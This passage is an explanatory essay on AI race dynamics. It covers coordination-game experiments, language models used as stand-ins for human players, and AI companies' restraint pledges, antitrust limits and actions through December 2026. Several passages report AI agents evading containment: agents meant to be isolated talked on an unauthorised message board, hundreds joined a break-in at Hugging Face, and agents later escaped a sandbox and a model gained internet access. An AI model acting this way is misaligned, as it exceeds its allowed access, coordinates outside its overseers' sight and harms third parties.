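Doubt alone can spoil a stag hunt, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, found with undergraduates in Texas. In each round, 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player earned 20 cents more for every extra level of the lowest effort in the group, and paid 10 cents for every level of their own effort. With a fixed 60 cents added, these were some of the payoffs:

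| Player's own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Everyone did best when everyone chose an effort of 7, so nobody could gain by undercutting the others. But the students could not talk to each other, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest effort in the group. Within ten rounds, 72% of them had dropped to an effort of 1.

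The students seem to have understood the game. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that some of them also played a version in which effort was free, so choosing 7 could never hurt them. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. After the cost of effort was restored, 84% were choosing the lowest level within five rounds.

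Some of the students then played in pairs, with the original payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

Group size explains part of the difference. Choosing 7 rather than 1 is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that nobody else will choose 1. That requires 50% confidence in a single partner, but about 95% confidence in each of 14 others who choose independently.

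Size was only part of the explanation, though, because students who changed partners every round showed no clear trend towards high or low effort. A player with a permanent partner could choose 7 after a bad round, hoping the partner would follow. Crawford thinks the version with permanent partners was the only one in which players tried to influence later choices, and that in the others they used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do.

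The leading AI developers are few and deal with one another repeatedly, so they are more like the permanent pairs than the large groups. But the experiment did not include groups of four or five, and the pairs always played last, after a lot of practice.

The same three economists ran another experiment in which pay depended on the group's median effort, so one person's low effort could not spoil the result. Those groups of nine nearly always settled at the median of their first round, whether it was high or low. The collapse of the large groups is the more relevant result if the danger from AI depends on the least careful developer, as it does in Polborn's model. If the danger depends on what a typical developer does, early habits may matter more.

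### A catastrophe with a hidden threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten of which cost 10 cents each and ten €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

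When everybody knows the threshold is 150, a fair share is 15 chips. A player who expects the others to contribute 135 can spend €5 on the last five chips and save €15, so that player is better off keeping the promise. But if nobody else contributes, a player gains nothing by contributing.

If players know only that the threshold is somewhere from 100 to 200, the game changes from a coordination problem to a prisoner's dilemma. Within that range, each extra €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer on top of the usual 5 cents. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together but only 20 cents to its buyer, so each player would rather someone else bought it.

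| What the players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the damage | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold, but not the damage (€10 to €20) | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| The damage, but not the threshold (100 to 200) | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no detectable difference, while uncertainty about where it would start made cooperation collapse.

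Players who knew the damage but not the threshold pledged 15.8 chips each on average, slightly more than the 14.7 pledged by players who knew both. But 82% of those who did not know the threshold then contributed less than they had pledged. When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one member fell far short. Pledges were therefore good evidence of what players would do only when keeping them was in the players' own interest. This is a reason to be cautious about AI companies' public promises of restraint.

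With these payoffs, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to the width of the range near such a dividing line. No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, but 40% did when it was between 145 and 155.

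Those players made a single decision, whereas real negotiators can watch one another and adjust. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six and could see one another's contributions. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups contributed that much. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, three of ten did.

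Other groups started with the same wide range and received a warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven of ten groups contributed at least $120. With a vaguer warning, between $84 and $156, only four did. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could easily be chance, but the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game.

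Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous, and the uncertainty is probably much wider than in any of these games. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, by contrast, both firms know where the safety threshold is. Outside evaluators could help locate it, but modestly better estimates might change very little.

### Choosing between Safe and Unsafe

None of these games has a prize for finishing first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) included one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. The design builds on the evolutionary race model that Han had published with other colleagues.

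In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They chose at the same time and then saw each other's moves. Each also earned a small payoff for the round:

| Player's own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, there was a 20% chance that it would end, which gives an average of nine rounds. When the race ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

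Winners who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would make them lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a loser faced none and kept the payoffs from each round.

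Suppose each player follows one strategy throughout. Their average earnings are then:

| Strategies | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe, against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, against always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

In the 10% version, always choosing Unsafe earns more than always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. In the 60% and 90% versions, players limited to these two strategies would be in a stag hunt. But players could also mix their moves, which makes restraint fragile. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, that move would carry only a 10% risk of a setback and would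 raise the player's average earnings from 59 to about 99.

### Two failed predictions

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to be related to how often that player chose Unsafe.

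The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced. The experiment showed no sign of a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a 10% maximum risk, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the new data came from later months, and 69% of the players were South African, compared with 23% in the version with a 60% maximum risk. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between versions were no longer statistically significant.

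### Did falling behind make players less careful?

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice vary with each factor. A positive coefficient means Unsafe was more likely. The last column applies each coefficient on its own to a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

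| Factor | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | about 0.06 | 55% |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the factor had no real connection with the choice. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

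The link with the rival's last move is the strongest of the three. We would expect it if people answer restraint with restraint and racing with racing, as they often do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It is significant in every version of this regression that includes it, but in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and just misses significance. Some of the link may therefore come from pairs who both played Unsafe a lot, rather than from players reacting to each other's latest move.

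The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. But when both chose Unsafe, the combined coefficients imply that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position has no significant effect in a simpler regression that averages over all these situations. The −0.296 is also not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice.

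The researchers found all three patterns by exploring the data, so the patterns are less certain than if they had been predicted in advance. If someone tests 20 patterns that are pure chance, about one will have a p-value below 0.05. Registering a hypothesis in advance prevents researchers from picking out that one afterwards. The pattern involving the rival's last move has a p-value of 0.002, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the pattern with a p-value of 0.048 could easily be chance. Neither pattern shows cause and effect, because each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. A new experiment could test these patterns by registering them first, or by having a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random.

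### A race with nothing to compare it to

The experiment does not measure the effect of competition, because every player had one rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk changed. Players may have chosen Unsafe because they wanted to beat someone, but Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in every round whatever the rival did. To separate these motives, researchers could have some people play alone for a fixed reward, or have pairs share the prize equally. If those players chose Unsafe much less often, competition would explain the difference.

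Players also could not send messages or make agreements, so the experiment cannot show whether people who want restraint would manage to arrange it. The pledges in the catastrophe games suggest that talking helps players cooperate when the payoffs support it, but those players were not racing for a prize.

The danger in the game also differed from the main danger from AI, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. An AI catastrophe would harm rivals and the public too, which could change how much care people take. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits, but still recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure. They did not test that advice, though their results are compatible with it.

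### Can language models stand in for people?

Trying all these variations on language models would be much cheaper than trying them on paid volunteers. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same race, with each model playing against one copy of itself. The team included both of the original researchers.

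The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. A researcher who used GPT-5-nano instead of people would have concluded that players are mostly cautious, and one who used Gemini would have concluded the opposite.

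GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but it seems to have reached it differently. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each population's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. If researchers changed the game so that rivals behaved better, people might respond while GPT-5.4-nano did not.

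People also varied far more than GPT-5-nano in how they played. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the human participants, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Running a model thousands of times would mostly produce more of the same few patterns.

Races with three to five players used only two OpenAI models, and adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the extra rivals may not have caused these differences.

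Small changes in a model's instructions can affect its choices more than the game does. Describing the company's executive as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference was almost unrelated to how they raced. Describing an executive to a model is therefore a poor way to simulate a person with the same attitude to risk.

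A model may also play plausibly without following the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Its choices in the race still looked like a strategy. Larger models may well track the game better, but these results do not show whether the seven did, so researchers would need to check each model before interpreting its moves.

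Models could still help researchers find confusing instructions or try out a design before they pay anyone to play. They are least reliable as substitutes for human players where there are no human results to check them against, such as in races where players can make agreements.

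## What happened when AI companies tried to hold back?

AI companies began making written promises of restraint in 2023, and over three years they made those promises depend more and more on what their rivals did. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest companies said they wanted to slow down together. By early December two of the companies had let outside evaluators in and OpenAI had twice paused some of its training, but the companies had not agreed on a limit on how fast to develop AI.

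### Promises that came to depend on rivals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. That was probably not the only reason, because some people in the industry, including Amodei, saw little use in a pause at that stage.

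Anthropic made its own promise that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it did not have specific safeguards ready before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Except in extreme emergencies, this commitment applied regardless of what rivals did. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Anthropic was promising to accept a payoff of 0 if it held back and its rivals did not.

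A year later Anthropic added that it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass one of these danger levels without similar safeguards, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the total risk. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety requirements. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment would not add meaningfully to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

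Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100. Three developers with OpenAI's clause score 80, and a fourth releases a high-risk system that scores 30. The clause would then allow the three to drop to just above 30. They could not undercut the fourth developer, but the least careful developer would still have set the level for everyone, much as in Polborn's model. OpenAI's check on overall risk might not prevent the drop, because once a rival has created a danger, OpenAI adds less risk by creating the same one.

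In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if its competitors did not. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Time magazine, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In several models of the race, too, a developer with a clear lead is best placed to slow down.

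If the companies gave their real reasons, they made these revisions because they were unsure what their rivals would do and because stopping alone would have little effect. In 2024 and 2025, the possibility of a careless rival was enough to make them weaken a promise.

### Everyone waiting for somebody else

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build their own successors. Felstead quotes the company's new position, which was that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and it could verify this. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not give the world a better way of deciding what to do.

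If every leading developer made this promise, they could all keep it and still race, because each would be waiting for the others to slow down first. To slow down, they would need a common starting date, or one developer willing to go first and see whether the others followed. Anthropic accepted that a credible pause would need agreed triggers, agreed terms for ending it, and someone to settle disputes.

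On 28 July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by more than 1,200 people, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

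Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the stag hunt, doubt at even a late step in that chain can start a race, so a public list of names has some value even if colleagues already knew each signatory's views. But few signatories had the authority to slow their companies down, so a developer that learns its rival's staff are worried still does not know what the rival will do.

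### The plan of 12 September

The question became more urgent in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

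This was Amodei's second reason for wanting to slow down, besides the faster pace of AI research. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

His essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Musk runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

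Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outsiders lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Coordination among democracies: companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

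He proposed that companies slow down enough to make their models safe and let evaluators confirm it, without asking anyone to stop training. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the choice of "pace" over "pause" to fatalism in the industry. If people there think that somebody will sooner or later build whatever can be built, an indefinite pause looks impractical to them, and that belief can itself help keep development going.

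ABC News reports that, for the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. Banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and setting a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". This is most plausible if the country's rivals slow down by the same amount, because their relative positions would then stay the same.

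Tan had doubted that a warning shot alone would slow a race. After this one, the leaders asked for evaluators, common rules and government help, all of which would change their situation. But their endorsements committed them to very little. The clearest new commitment came from Altman, who said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators.

### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

A joint slowdown may violate American antitrust law because it is an agreement to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification. Felstead warns that a court might put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing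 not to develop or release their products.

The risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met set safety standards. Felstead compares three versions:

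- Each developer decides for itself whether to stop. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but a developer that stops alone may achieve little.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product.
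- The developers sign an agreement with one another. This carries the greatest risk.

A developer that distrusts its rivals wants commitments, notifications, verification and penalties, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

The law penalises restraint only when companies agree on it. This legal risk, like the cost of idle data centres, lowers the payoff from joint restraint, so developers in a stag hunt need more trust in one another before they hold back.

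Companies could argue that safety justifies the agreement, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause aimed at catastrophic risks. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and possible triple damages.

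Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in California on 18 September on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The suit shows that public statements alone can bring legal trouble, though it does not show that the companies made a binding agreement.

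### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. Earlier in the year, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

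The companies' requests may also have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission to talk. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption from competition rules at the same time.

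Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and offer a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion has good economic grounds. If four companies delay their next models together, they save billions of dollars in training costs, and their customers have few better products to switch to. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the companies delayed a model because it was dangerous or because it was expensive.

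For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts of varied political views whether a safety slowdown should get special treatment under antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One cited the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so their answers can't be treated as a survey of the profession.

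Other lawyers think current law allows more coordination. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. In a March article in Lawfare, Felstead suggested that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

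Antitrust law is a good explanation for why companies have not agreed on a joint limit on the pace of AI development, but it does not explain well why any one company fails to slow down, since a company can do that without anyone's permission. It also does not stop a company from hiring evaluators and letting them publish their findings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can see each other's progress may limit their own pace without a contract, although a court might still infer an agreement if they did so after endorsing the same plan.

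### The White House, investors and China

President Trump accepted on 13 September that some regulation was necessary, but said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He later described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy. An American company that slowed down would therefore be going against its government's wishes as well as helping its rivals.

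David Sacks thought the companies had a different motive. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that suit the industry. Safety rules can favour large firms. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $100 million spends half. Sacks's test is fair to a leader who says that slowing down is worth almost any sacrifice, but less fair to one who says that it works only if rivals slow down too, because that leader would have sincere reasons to wait for a common rule.

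Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, at valuations that Martin puts above a trillion dollars each. AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. This is the investor pressure described earlier as part of momentum. Karpf (2026), who does not think the industry should police itself, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was winning the race it wanted to slow.

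On the weekend of the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale is a bigger sacrifice than an endorsement, but it does not slow training. It may even make heavy spending easier, since OpenAI would not have to please new shareholders.

The companies also had rivals that had not agreed to anything. Amodei accepts that this limits his plan. He writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", which he considers a serious threat to national security.

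The size of that lead is uncertain. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and found that the best model that anyone could download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

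If American AI companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on as before, the delay they gain by the time China catches up equals their original lead, however much they slow down. Suppose the lead is three months. At half speed, the Americans stay ahead for six months, by which time AI has reached the level it would otherwise have reached in three. At 80% speed, they stay ahead for 15 months, but the delay is still three months.

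Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, coordination among democracies would provide only a fraction of that. The true lead may be longer, because the leading companies have stronger, unreleased models. Chinese developers also learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too. If they slowed by half as much as the Americans did, a three-month lead would allow a six-month slowdown. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should protect it. Amodei wants to keep export controls, which would lengthen the lead but might also make China less willing to join an agreement.

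Downloadable models create a further difficulty because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once a developer has published them. Moonshot did show some restraint. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the model Moonshot released was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

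### What the companies did by December

The most concrete result was access for outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

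Evaluators like these can shorten the monitoring lag only if they look at the right things and report quickly, and a company that can ask for a delay could lengthen the lag again. They can tell the public whether a company keeps its own promises, but the companies have not yet made a joint promise about speed for them to enforce.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice, in response to specific incidents rather than to slow the pace of AI development. It announced the first pause on 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Fortune reported that agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running them. In *Managing frontier AI risk*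 (2026), OpenAI said that a research model had gained limited internet access. When OpenAI resumed work, it removed live internet access from its frontier training and built a system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds.

So OpenAI stopped alone, at the height of the race. This is consistent with the structural account. OpenAI was repairing a fault in its own systems, and another escape could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. OpenAI got most of the benefit of the repair, whereas a company that slows down to give the whole field more time bears the whole burden for a small part of the benefit. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its Astra model, in the week of Amodei's essay, while it strengthened the safeguards, and the same reasoning applies there. All three delays show that a developer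 can slow down when it thinks its own product is unsafe.

The government also acted, despite Trump's first response. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. As Gan points out, the Accord sets no limit on speed. The administration was willing to have companies checked but didn't want to risk the lead over China by having them slow down.

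In November Amodei went further and outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards such a law, though he still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

| | Done by early December 2026 | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators working inside Anthropic, and agreements between OpenAI and four evaluators | Auditors at six companies by 31 December |
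| Pauses | Two by OpenAI, after failures in its own security | A verified pause by several companies |
| Limits on speed | No common limit | Amodei's proposed law and OpenAI's capability limits |
| Antitrust | A lawsuit against four companies | An exemption or official guidance |
| China | White House steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents | Joint testing, or a limit on self-improving AI |

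### How would anyone measure a limit?

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in stages, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

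They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a probability of 25% to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. If it gives 50%, its perplexity is 2, so a lower figure means better predictions. When the probabilities vary, the formula uses their geometric mean. A cap on capability would then be a perplexity that no model could go below without approval. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that an evaluator can calculate for almost any language model.

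Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at mathematics or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Companies that had reached the limit would then compete on reinforcement learning, as navies competed in cruisers after the Washington treaty capped their battleships.

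Kaplan's criticism is persuasive whether or not one trusts Anthropic's motives. The exchange was still unusual, because two close rivals were arguing in public about how to define a limit, and one of them had released figures that companies often keep private. A broader set of tests would be harder to game but also harder to agree on, since each company would know which tests favoured it.

### Twelve weeks of evidence

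Meanwhile the companies kept releasing better models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By 17 November Epoch AI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months.

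These releases show that the leaders' statements did not stop the race. The top developers are nearly tied, and several models of AI races predict that developers take the least care in that situation. But the releases are weak evidence that pacing has failed, because companies start work on a model months before releasing it. Much of the work on the November models may predate the September essay.

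The index is also too coarse to show a modest slowdown this early. Suppose all the leading developers had cut their progress from 14 points a year to 10 on 12 September. By 5 December, 12 weeks later, the best score would have been only about 0.9 points lower than without the cut, and a single release had just raised it by five. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, which is equivalent to about 0.4 points of progress at 14 points a year. The hypothetical cut would be easier to see after a full year, when the difference would reach four points.

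Even then, nobody would know how fast AI would have advanced without the slowdown. If AI systems are speeding up the research, developers could slow down a lot and still progress faster than the old trend. Amodei made this point in September, when he warned that progress would "still seem fast".

Rivals can sometimes reach an agreement in 12 weeks. The Washington naval conference opened on 12 November 1921 and produced its treaty on 6 February 1922, just over 12 weeks later. But the negotiators were governments, which had the power to bind their own navies and faced no antitrust law. Even then, it took years to find out which limits would hold. AI companies have had evaluators in place for a few weeks, and the first deadlines under the Accord have not yet passed.

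Better evidence would come from a developer that held back a finished model even though it had had no recent accident and a rival was close behind. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm that the delay was real, and the rival's next release would show whether the rival had held back too.

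## Is structural pressure a reason or an excuse?

In September 2026 the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, but by early December their companies still had no common limit on speed. According to the structural account, the cause was their situation, which included rivals they could not trust, antitrust law, investors and a government determined to stay ahead of China. Several critics think this explanation excuses the leaders too easily.

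### Could four people simply agree?

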